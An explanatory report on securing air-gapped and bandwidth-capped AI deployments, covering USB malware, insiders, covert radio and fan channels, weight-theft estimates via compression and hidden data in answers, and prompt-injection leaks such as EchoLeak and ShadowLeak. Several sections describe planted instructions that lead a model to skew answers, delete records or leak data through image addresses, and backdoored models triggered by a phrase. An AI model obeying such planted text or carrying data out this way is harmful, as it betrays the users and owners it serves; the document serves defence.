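An air gap removes the network paths out of a site, but staff still carry drives, updates and documents across the boundary. Attackers have exploited this since the mid-2000s. Isolated computers also give off radio waves, magnetic fields and noise, which researchers have used to send data to a nearby receiver. When an isolated network spans several sites, only encryption protects the traffic between them.

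### Removable drives

The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of malware then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All 17 were built for espionage, attacked Windows computers, and used USB drives to cross the gap. About half could only carry data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance which files to steal. The rest could also carry commands in.

GPU hosts usually run Linux, so malware of this kind is more likely to infect an analyst's terminal or the laptop that downloads models. From a terminal, an intruder could read prompts and answers without accessing a GPU host.

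One well-documented group is GoldenJackal, which spies on governments and diplomats. ESET found its tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and at a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET never recovered some parts of the embassy toolset and inferred their role from the group's later tools. The attack probably worked like this:

1. Malware on an internet-connected PC waits for someone to insert a USB drive. It copies itself to the drive, hides a folder there, and takes on the folder's name and icon.
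2. An employee plugs the drive into an air-gapped PC and clicks on what looks like the folder. The malware installs itself and writes a description of the PC to the drive.
3. When the drive returns to the connected PC, the malware sends the description to the attackers' server. The server replies with programs for the isolated PC.
4. The next time the drive reaches the isolated PC, the malware there runs those programs without another click.
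5. Stolen files travel back on the drive, and a program on the connected PC uploads them.

The same program ran on both PCs, and every 15 minutes it tried to contact an internet address to check which side of the air gap it was on. An internal firewall that logs refused connections would have recorded the attempts made from the isolated network. Those records could have exposed the program, because nothing on an isolated network should be trying to reach the internet.

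More recent tools use the same method. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a group backed by North Korea. One program hides commands and stolen data in a fake recycle bin on the drive. Another hides the user's files and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, which infect a new computer when opened. Park inferred the likely targets from a decoy document, so the case is stronger evidence of the attackers' current capabilities than of any actual theft.

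These relays depend on drives going back and forth. If a site keeps or destroys every drive that enters, stolen files cannot leave on one, and the attackers never learn what they have infected. Malware that gets in can still do damage without anything coming back out. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) cites Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that spread through infected USB drives and attacked industrial control systems, particularly in nuclear facilities.

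Operators can also stop computers from running programs directly from a drive, and keep Windows up to date. More than three-quarters of the malware sets that ESET compared used malicious shortcuts or autorun files, which Windows can open automatically. Microsoft had fixed more than 10 critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts over the previous decade, but an isolated PC gets such fixes only when someone imports them. According to ESET, security software on the PC can block several types of attack, but it also needs regular updates.

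The true number of such attacks is probably higher. Security companies find new malware largely through reports their products send from customers' computers, and products on an isolated network cannot send any. Several of the 17 sets had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

### Infected software and insiders

Attackers can hide malware in software that staff intend to import. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* relays an account of Ramsay, which attached copies of itself to every program file it found on removable drives and shared folders. Staff then probably carried an infected program to an isolated computer. Investigators could not establish how the attackers retrieved the documents that Ramsay collected.

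The signature check inside the boundary would catch a program that Ramsay had altered, but not malicious code that an attacker slipped in before the publisher signed the release. An operator could wait a few weeks before importing non-urgent releases to give other users time to discover a bad one, but this would also delay security fixes.

Some attacks rely on a helper inside the site who prepares a drive, runs the malware on the isolated computer and collects the results. ESET calls the malware for these attacks "offline frameworks" because no internet-connected computer takes part.

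A dishonest employee may be the most serious threat to model weights at an air-gapped site. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. Operators can lock or remove USB ports, search people and bags at the exit, and require two people for any work on the machines that store weights. These measures make theft harder for one person, but two employees working together could defeat the two-person rule. Searches also cannot find a design secret that someone has memorised.

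The SL5 draft sorts staff into five levels by access, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. The top two levels also require interviews with the employee and their referees. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest substitute for government clearance that a private company can manage, but ask whether it is enough against a foreign intelligence service. Companies may need government help with vetting, which could require new laws.

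### Documents and models that carry an attack

AI gives attackers another way across an air gap, because they can use text in a document to manipulate a model without any malware. Suppose an isolated government site imports a supplier's report that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to describe the supplier as reliable. The file passes the virus scan because it contains only text. Weeks later, an analyst asks the model to compare suppliers, and the application adds the report to the prompt, so the model may follow the hidden instruction.

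Prompt injection at such a site can do several kinds of harm:

- **Altered answers.** The model praises the supplier or leaves out a failed inspection. An omission is especially hard to notice, because the analyst sees a fluent summary with nothing obviously wrong in it.
- **Destroyed or changed data.** If the model's tools can write to a database, the instructions may lead it to delete records or change a figure.
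- **Spread within the site.** A model that can edit shared documents may copy the instructions into them, where they can affect other users' sessions.
- **Contaminated exports.** The model may place false statements in a summary that staff then approve for release. It may also add instructions aimed at an AI assistant outside the site, which could have an internet connection and access to other records.

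The injected instructions cannot make the model upload a file or fetch further instructions, because there is no outside connection. In the attacks on ChatGPT and AgentCore, the researchers sent a command, read the result and chose the next one. An attacker who plants a document at an isolated site has to write every instruction beforehand, perhaps without knowing which tools the model has, and may never find out whether the attack worked.

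Not seeing the results of an injection is a real handicap for an attacker. In the Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4.7 described earlier, injections succeeded far more often when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. An attacker could still plant 100 documents in material that the site is likely to import, but could not use the results to improve them. An approved export weakens this protection if it reaches the attacker, since a published report that repeats a planted sentence would show that the instructions had worked.

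A tampered model is harder to detect than a hostile document. If someone tampered with the model before release so that it misbehaves only when it reads a particular phrase, it will pass the signature check and the test questions at import. The attacker can deliver the phrase in a document months later. If the tampering happened during training, the publisher may not know about it.

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data much like outside hardware, because both can carry an attack from an earlier supplier. An attack hidden in data may take effect when a company trains a model on the data, or later when a finished model reads it. They warn that attacks on software and on training data could do more harm together. They also say that reliable screening will require research breakthroughs that may not come.

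For now, limiting what the model can do is a better defence than trying to detect every bad document. Its tools should have read-only access wherever possible, a person should approve deletions, and backups should sit on storage the model and its tools cannot change. If each answer links to the passages it relies on, an analyst can check the claims that matter. The links will not reveal documents the model ignored, so someone still needs to read the main sources before important decisions. A second model's opinion is a limited check, because that model may read the same document and follow the same instructions in it.

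### Radio waves, magnetic fields and fan noise

A covert channel sends data through something not designed to carry it. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has spent years building such channels from ordinary computer parts. Each requires the attacker to first get malware onto the isolated computer, usually by one of the routes above, and then to have a receiver nearby.

Guri's RAMBO attack sends data using radio signals from a computer's memory. Moving data between the processor and memory causes rapid changes in electric current, which give off weak radio waves. In the simplest version, the malware writes to memory continuously for a fixed time to send a 1 and pauses for the same time to send a 0. A radio receiver with an inexpensive antenna picks up the pattern. At three metres, Guri sent 1,000 bits per second with 2 to 4% of the bits wrong. At seven metres, the rate fell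 to 100 bits per second, with no recorded errors. Rates of 5,000 bits per second or more produced too many errors to be useful.

The attack also worked from inside a virtual machine. But Guri tested it on desktop PCs with 16 gigabytes of memory, and notes that heavy activity from other programs can disrupt the signal. A busy GPU host in a rack of similar machines would be a much noisier place to transmit from.

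In an earlier experiment, *Fansmitter*, malware changed the speed of a computer's fans, and a smartphone in the same room decoded the sound from up to eight metres away. The highest data rate was 900 bits per hour. Later work did the same with graphics card fans over several metres. In a data centre, the noise of hundreds of other fans would make the signal hard to pick out.

A newer attack sends data through the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han used malware that alternates between calculations and memory reads, which makes the current and the field fluctuate at a controllable frequency. One frequency stands for 0 and another for 1. They measured 990 fluctuations a second with 10 memory reads per cycle, and 428 with 80 reads.

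The malware doesn't need administrator rights, and the magnetic sensor costs about $3. Xiao and colleagues reported a data rate above 133 bits per second and an error rate below 1.2%. They also sent text through a 25-centimetre concrete wall and out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. They tested consumer graphics cards, so the results may not apply to a rack of data-centre GPUs, where many power cables produce overlapping magnetic fields.

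The speeds determine what an attacker could steal. At 1,000 bits per second, a 512-bit encryption key would take about half a second to send, while a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, would take about 250 years.

| Channel | Tested over | Best rate | 512-bit key | Page of text | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory radio, fast | 3 m | 1,000 bits/s | 0.5 seconds | 24 seconds | 250 years |
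| Memory radio, slow | 7 m | 100 bits/s | 5 seconds | 4 minutes | 2,500 years |
| GPU magnetic field | A 25 cm wall | 133 bits/s | 4 seconds | 3 minutes | 1,900 years |
| Fan noise | Up to 8 m | 900 bits/hour | 34 minutes | 27 hours | 1 million years |

The best rates for the magnetic field and fan noise may not hold at the greatest distance or through the wall. Even at the fastest rate in the table, the 8-gigabyte model mentioned earlier would take two years to leak. These channels therefore threaten keys, passwords and short documents. A stolen key is most useful to someone who already has the data it unlocks, such as an encrypted drive or a recording of encrypted traffic.

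Guri lists several defences, each with a drawback:

| Defence | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Keep radio receivers several metres away | Takes space and costs money |
| Watch for suspicious memory activity | Many false alarms |
| Watch for unexpected radio signals | Many false alarms |
| Add random memory activity to drown the signal | Slows the computer, and malware with enough privileges can stop it |
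| Jam the radio frequencies | Interferes with other equipment and uses power |
| Enclose the computer in metal | High cost and maintenance |

Distance is the most widely useful of these because all the signals weaken with distance, including the magnetic field that passed through the Faraday cage. A guarded zone around the server room, with no phones or other personal electronics inside, makes it hard to place a receiver. An insider could still hide a small sensor there, or behind a wall that the operator doesn't control. The heavy shielding in the SL5 draft makes sense against a foreign intelligence service, but few hospitals or banks could justify it.

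In its 2021 study, ESET found no publicly documented attack that had used a physical covert channel, despite years of publicity for research on such channels. It advises defenders to address the methods known malware uses first. For most sites, that means controlling USB drives before buying shielding. Blocking the drives also helps against covert channels, since an attacker has to get malware inside before it can transmit.

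### Encrypted links between isolated sites

An air-gapped network that spans two cities often relies on cables that someone else owns, so encryption has to protect the traffic between sites, as physical separation does inside each building.

Two announcements in December 2026 raised doubts about some of that encryption. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) advised owners of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat. The advice came shortly before a 1 January deadline in the agency's existing transition plan.

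Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, and the companies said they pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected algorithms in the statement, and they are withholding their methods. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

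An operator therefore cannot tell from these announcements whether its own links are at risk. It still has reason to act now, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Traffic recorded today may include prompts, answers and retrieved files. A patient's history or the name of an intelligence source may still be sensitive in 20 years, whereas model weights lose much of their value once better models appear.

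The SL5 draft's pair of encryption devices from different suppliers may help less here than it seems. If both devices use the same mathematical method, a weakness in that method could affect both. An operator should check which algorithms each device uses and ask for post-quantum protection in both. Even before the announcements, Thiergart and colleagues had asked whether any long-distance link could withstand an attack by a capable state, however many devices it passes through.

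Moving to the new standards protects future traffic but not traffic that someone has already recorded. For the most sensitive material, the operator can avoid the link and send encrypted drives under guard. This is slower and brings back the risks of removable media and dishonest couriers.

Sites with no outside links also depend on cryptography, because they check the digital signatures on imported updates. A malicious update would pass this check if an attacker could forge the publisher's signature. Neither announcement says that anyone can do this, but the NSA warns that signature checks built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some equipment may need replacing. Organisations buying GPU servers now should ask whether the firmware uses post-quantum signatures. For older equipment, they can get the publisher's hash through a separate trusted channel,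 such as a printed list delivered by hand, and compare it with the file's hash before installation.

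## Capping outbound bandwidth to protect model weights

The radio and fan-noise channels that Guri built are too slow to steal a large model, since a terabyte would take centuries to send. A bandwidth cap also slows data theft, though less severely, because it enforces a limit on how much data can leave over an ordinary network connection per unit of time. Users still get their answers, which are small, but an attacker who controls the host cannot send the weights out quickly. Caps appeal to companies that sell answers over the internet and so cannot use an air gap.

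Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposed in 2024 that AI companies cap outbound bandwidth to protect model weights. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt gave about a 60% chance that restricting uploads and compressing the model's output would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees.

### What a cap slows down

The time needed to steal data is its size in bits divided by the bandwidth cap. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so stealing it at 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

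| Data | At 1,000 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 93 days |
| Weights, 8 gigabytes | 64 seconds | 1.8 hours | 18 hours |
| Document, 1 megabyte | 0.008 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Access key, 40 bytes | Under 1 millisecond | Under 1 millisecond | Under 1 millisecond |

A bandwidth cap can protect large model weights, but it does almost nothing to protect documents or keys. Even at 1 Mbit/s, an attacker could take 3.6 million pages of plain text a day. A hospital that runs a public model on patient files therefore has little reason to install a cap.

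A cap also does little to protect small additions to a public model. Many organisations train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts an existing model for their own work. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post by Rinberg, puts the typical adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes and estimates that a team of about 20 people receives 0.7 gigabytes of output a day. Under a cap set at that level, a 10-megabyte adapter would leak in about 20 minutes and a 200-megabyte adapter in about seven hours.

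For full-sized weights, the protection a cap gives depends on how much legitimate data has to leave. Suppose the bank's internal assistant sends 5 megabytes of answers an hour, or 120 megabytes a day. With a daily limit of 200 megabytes, it would take 11 years to send out the 810 gigabytes of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model.

A large public service has far less room to set a cap that protects its weights, because its normal output is large relative to the model. Rinberg estimates, very roughly, that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A cap that let all the answers through would also let the whole model through in about a day. A commenter on Rinberg's post suggests 1 to 10 terabytes for both the model and each data centre's daily output, which gives a similar result.

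An attacker who used the whole connection could copy the model out in 24 hours, but every request would fail during that time, and one objection in the comments is that somebody would surely notice. The objection is fair, and it means a careful thief would be limited to the spare capacity the operator keeps for busy periods. If answers normally fill 60% of the cap, the remaining 40% would carry the model out in two and a half days without slowing any customer's requests. Monitoring has to find the thief within the time the cap allows, which is one day in the worst case.

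### Where to enforce it

Like the egress proxy, the cap belongs on separate equipment. A switch or firewall can enforce it, but anyone with that device's administrator password can raise it. The strongest version is a link whose hardware cannot run faster than the cap, such as an old 10 Mbit/s network port.

The cap has to cover every route out of the site, because an intruder will use whichever route is uncapped. On the two-node cluster, answers leave through the gateway and logs through the collector, but an intruder might also send data out through a backup service or the management network.

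Capping each server separately is not enough, because a large provider runs copies of the same model on many servers, and an attacker who controls them all can take a different piece from each. Suppose the model's weights take up one terabyte and 1,000 servers can each send 1 Mbit/s. One server would need 93 days to leak the weights, but all 1,000 together would need only 2.2 hours, with each sending one gigabyte.

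The operator therefore needs to cap the whole site's outbound traffic. But if a company keeps the same model at five sites, an attacker inside all five could steal the weights in a fifth of the time it would take from one. The company can divide one overall allowance among the sites, or keep its most valuable model at fewer of them.

Demand for answers varies during the day, and a fixed speed limit would make users wait at busy times. A common solution is to grant a data allowance at a steady rate, let the unused part build up to a maximum, and hold traffic back only when the allowance runs out. The most that can leave in any period is the steady rate multiplied by the time, plus the maximum saved. At 0.1 Mbit/s with up to 1 gigabyte saved, no more than about 2.1 gigabytes can leave in a day, however the attacker times the transfer.

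The operator can also restrict which messages may use the bandwidth allowance. In their 2025 paper on inference verification, Rinberg and colleagues recommend matching every message that leaves an inference server to an incoming request. A compromised host then cannot start a transfer on its own, and the attacker needs an account to send requests from.

### Anthropic's controls

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced bandwidth controls that restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the controls preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new security measures, many of which follow established practice elsewhere.

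In its announcement, Anthropic said it expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. To set any limit, staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, which the company says has already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also described the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought weights might eventually need.

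In February 2026, Anthropic put outbound bandwidth controls first in a list of ten notable protections for weights. It said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The programme does not aim to stop state attackers who use previously unknown flaws, or insiders with access to the systems that process weights. Neither the 2025 report nor the February list gives the bandwidth limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

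The controls were still on the list six months later, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's next risk report. Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten protections without revealing which six, so the public cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits have known gaps. The company also expects its weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and each new site needs a cap.

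Anthropic has been testing stricter isolation. Its *Previous goals* describes a plan to simulate isolated networks on a very small scale, with "green lines" for limited remote connections. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May 2026 the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, the company had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, though it had put little work into matching physical security. It now plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. A limited remote connection into such an environment would be a natural place for a tight cap on outbound bandwidth.

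### The SL5 draft's hardware cap

NIST's control SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration but sets no data rate. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues interpret it as requiring hardware that limits the rate of outbound data from each weight enclave. They want this limit to protect the weights even if monitoring misses the theft completely, though organisations must still monitor traffic and look for hidden data.

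The draft does not specify how low the limit should be. The right limit depends on the size of the model and how long the owner wants a theft to take, and Thiergart and colleagues list the threshold as an open question. They also state that the control assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that the organisation needs other controls where this is false. By Rinberg's estimates, the assumption is false for a service as large as OpenAI's, but it is much more plausible for the internal research that the draft addresses.

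### Estimating how long a hidden theft would take

An attacker may not be able to use the whole cap. In Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, the attacker controls an inference server, but the operator checks that all outgoing traffic looks like normal answers. The attacker therefore opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them. The theft takes

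T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where:

- **T** is the number of days until the whole model is out.
- **M** is the size of the model in bits.
- **c** is the fraction of that size that remains after the attacker compresses the weights. A value of 1/32 means that the attacker has to move one thirty-second of the original.
- **E** is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
- **N** is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day.
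- **s** is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

If the operator has a fixed probability p of detecting the attack on any given day, an attack that takes T days has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing undetected.

Brown and colleagues use rough values to model a theft of GPT-4. They assume the model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 28.8 trillion bits. The attacker has up to 200,000 accounts among 100 million daily users, and up to a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data. Each text user is assumed to receive ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. At these upper limits, the attacker gets 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 megabytes. Stealing the full model would take 6,000 days, and stealing a copy compressed to 1/32 of its size would take 188 days.

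The same calculation for services that also send other media gives much shorter times:

| What an average user receives each day | Full-size weights | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

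Brown and colleagues put the daily chance of detection at 0.1%. For the text service, the attacker would then have a 0.2% chance of getting the full-size model out undetected and an 83% chance with the compressed one.

Media files can speed up the theft of model weights more than compression does. A single image a day cuts the time needed to steal the weights about 51-fold, while compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts it 32-fold. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce speech and images. The language model then sends only text to the other servers, so the operator can tightly cap the bandwidth of that internal link.

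The detection figure is the weakest part of the model. It stays at 0.1% whether the attacker uses 200 accounts or 200,000, although Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a larger operation would presumably be easier to spot. The times also assume that the operator inspects outbound traffic. If nobody checks, the attacker can fill the connection with weights, and T becomes M × c divided by the daily cap in bits.

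### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies already compress models to cut the cost of running them, but a compressed model must still answer quickly, and Brown and colleagues put the practical limit at about fourfold. A thief can compress the model further, because the stolen file doesn't have to run until the thief has repaired it elsewhere.

The method splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with a reference to the nearest match in a table of typical patterns. It then does the same to the remaining errors, up to four times. After stealing the compressed data, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the tables and trains the model again on ordinary text to repair the damage.

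The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression, although the ratio is closer to 14. They then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights and the same retraining scored 25.6%, about as well as guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights rather than the retraining.

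The test score probably understates the damage. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts web text, the loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, or about 50% more uncertainty over each next token. The theft estimates assume compression to 1/32 of the original size, which is more extreme than this result supports. In the nearest test, at 0.58 bits per parameter, the MMLU score dropped to 48.4%. At 14-fold compression, the text-only theft would take 431 days instead of 188, and the chance of finishing undetected would be 65%.

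Results for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, were worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. It was retrained on only 50 million tokens, which may explain much of the drop, but a thief who wants a good copy evidently has to retrain the model.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. They measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but lacked the resources to check whether the compressed model still worked. In another family of models, the match improved as the models got bigger, which is a reason to take the projection seriously. But the two models they compressed, retrained and tested are far smaller than the models worth stealing.

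Until someone tests a large model, an owner could reasonably plan for 1.15 bits per parameter. Multiplying that figure by the number of parameters is better than dividing the file size by 14, because many models are already stored at lower precision. A private model the size of Kimi K3, at about 4.5 bits per parameter, would shrink only about fourfold.

Compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 58 gigabytes. Copying it out at 1 Mbit/s would take just over five days, compared with 75 days for the full 810 gigabytes. To make stealing the compressed copy take at least a year, the owner would have to limit the whole site's outbound traffic to about 160 megabytes a day. That would be enough for the bank's assistant but not for a public service.

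Compressing the weights also takes a lot of computation on the compromised servers, which the operator might notice. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker could compress the model in small pieces to keep the extra load down.

### Sending less legitimate data

The operator can compress data too. Compressing answers before they cross the boundary and decompressing them outside lets the same service run under a lower bandwidth cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested three ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper with two co-authors from Anthropic.

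**Exact compression** uses a copy of a small language model on each side of the boundary to predict the next token of the answer. The more likely a token is, the shorter its code. The copy outside makes the same predictions, so it can recover the exact text. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced answers to about 18% of their original size, and small adapters trained on particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, brought that down to 9%. For comparison, gzip reduces most text to about a third.

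The large model first rewrites its answer as briefly as it can, and the software then compresses the result. On mathematics and coding problems, this reduced answers to about 3% of their original size. The user does not see the original wording, which may be fine for a solved equation but not for a draft contract.

A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a certain step is correct. The large model inside answers each question with one bit. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because an identical copy of the small model can run inside and generate the same ones. The large model therefore sends out ten bits instead of a full answer of several thousand.

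The questions often fail to correct the small model's answers. On easier benchmarks, ten replies from the large model fixed 23 to 72% of the problems that only the large model had solved, and on harder benchmarks they fixed 7 to 38%. Some of that improvement did not depend on the large model, because the small model did nearly as well on several benchmarks when it answered its own questions, and did better on a set of competition mathematics problems. Rinberg's post says the method is not ready for production.

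For a service that sends a terabyte a day and has a one-terabyte model, the post estimates that exact compression would increase the worst-case time to steal the model from one day to about five, or ten with the adapters. Rewriting might increase it to 20 days, and the questions would increase it to 250 days if they worked every time.

A thief can roughly cancel these gains by compressing the weights. If a large provider compresses its answers tenfold and the thief compresses the weights 14-fold, stealing them still takes about a day, as it did with no compression on either side. Compressing the answers still helps, because the thief can compress the weights either way.

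Leaving data out can reduce outbound traffic more than compressing it. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing it before the answer leaves the enclave. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, this cuts the traffic by 90%. Any system that monitors the reasoning for misbehaviour would then have to run inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest combining results before export, or having the protected model send out only a broad plan for an experiment and less capable models outside carry it out.

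Another option is to cap only the traffic that looks suspicious, so that ordinary answers can leave without a limit. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculates that if one gigabyte a day could leave without passing through a filter, two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to exfiltrate. He notes that compression would shorten that time. This approach would protect the weights only as well as the filter recognises data hidden in answers.

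### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried to protect the weights themselves. They retrained a small model to make its weights harder to compress, but this made compression only 3 to 10% harder, too little to offset a 14-fold reduction. They then considered periodically altering the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker can undo much of this. In a test, the researchers recovered a usable layer with little computing, although rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

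A watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a stolen copy, was more successful. Tiny changes to randomly chosen weights encode 128 bits that record when and where the owner made the copy. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one GPU. If the weights turned up elsewhere, the owner could read the mark and learn which data centre they came from.

All 128 bits of the mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. This was a gentle test, since the compression experiment used about 800 times as much retraining after replacing every weight with an approximation. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The owner also has to obtain the stolen weights to read it, so a watermark would pose little risk to a government that ran the model in secret.

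## Data that leaves in the model's own answers

A bandwidth cap slows the theft of weights, but it still has to let answers through, and those answers can carry data out. Data can leave this way from both air-gapped and egress-controlled hosts, because a host is useful only if people receive its answers. With allowlisted egress, a gateway passes answers to staff or customers. At an air-gapped site, analysts read answers on terminals and export some.

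An answer can leak private data even if the host never opens a forbidden connection. The reader's device may send the data elsewhere when it displays the answer, or a compromised host may hide data in the choice of words. Someone watching the encrypted traffic may be able to work out the topic from the size and timing of the packets.

### When the reader's device sends the data

Many chat programs let a model format its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. If an answer contains an image, the reader's browser fetches it from the address the model wrote. The server there receives the full address, so an image at "attacker.example/salary-84000" reveals the salary to the attacker as soon as the answer appears.

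Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025. It worked like this:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection misses them.
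2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive details it has found into the address of an image. Microsoft's output filter removes links written in the usual way, but misses a variant of Markdown that puts the address on a separate line.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The page has a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load material, and the attacker's server is not on it. The image address therefore points to a Microsoft Teams preview service, which is on the list and fetches any address it receives.
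5. Teams contacts the attacker's server, which records the stolen details.

The employee saw at most what looked like a broken image, and the email had told Copilot not to mention it. Egress rules on the machines running the model would not have helped, because the request came from the employee's device. The approved Teams service played the same role as the approved server in the Vercel case.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the variant links from outside content. They call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a working product, but researchers had demonstrated such leaks before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which a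 malicious email led Copilot to hide inbox data in a link. The user had to click the link for the data to leak.

A later attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can read a user's Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an email contained invisible instructions for the agent to find private details in the inbox and visit a web address that included them. The researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's servers made the request, not the user's device, so neither the user's browser nor their company's monitoring software could record it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by September 2025.

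An operator therefore needs both client restrictions, which stop leaks through displayed answers, and an egress proxy, which restricts requests from tools.

### Restricting what the client displays

The simplest defence is to display answers as text, with no images or working links. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a similar leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer rendering links.

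If users need links to sources, the application can build them itself. The model writes only "source 3", and the application adds the link to the third document it retrieved. Because the model never writes an address, any stolen data in its answer would have to appear in the visible text.

An application that must allow URLs in the model's answers should first convert each answer to the HTML the browser will display, then remove every URL that is not on an approved list. The order matters because a link can be written in more than one way, and Microsoft's filter looked for one and missed another. The browser's own list of allowed servers should include only those that cannot fetch other URLs on request. An administrator can test each server by asking it to load an outside page.

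The reader's network matters as much as the host's. A terminal inside an isolated site cannot reach the attacker's server, so the image fails to load. But in some systems sold as air-gapped, such as the cluster that damocelj describes, users connect through a VPN. If their laptops also have internet access, an attack like EchoLeak can work even though the GPU hosts have no outbound connection. Exported files carry the same risk, because an email program outside the site may turn a plain-text address into a link or fetch a preview of it. The export guard should reject addresses that the recipient does not need.

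OpenAI offers a broader restriction called Lockdown Mode. It announced the feature on 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026), and began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting changes:

- Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so it sends no live requests to outside sites.
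- ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web.
- Deep Research and agent mode are off.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, and users cannot let code written in its Canvas editor access the network.

These restrictions would block both routes described above. Willison, who has often criticised AI companies' defences against prompt injection, thought the design looked really good. It removes the requests that would carry the data out, so it does not depend on recognising a malicious instruction.

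Lockdown Mode does not stop injected instructions from reaching the model, so a malicious file can still make an answer wrong. It also leaves some routes open, because Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, keeps its network access, and administrators of company-managed workspaces decide which connected apps stay on. OpenAI advises them against letting ChatGPT write to an app if outsiders might see the result. A comment on a public web page, for example, could carry a customer's record just as an image address could. OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting prevents all leaks.

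### How text can hide data

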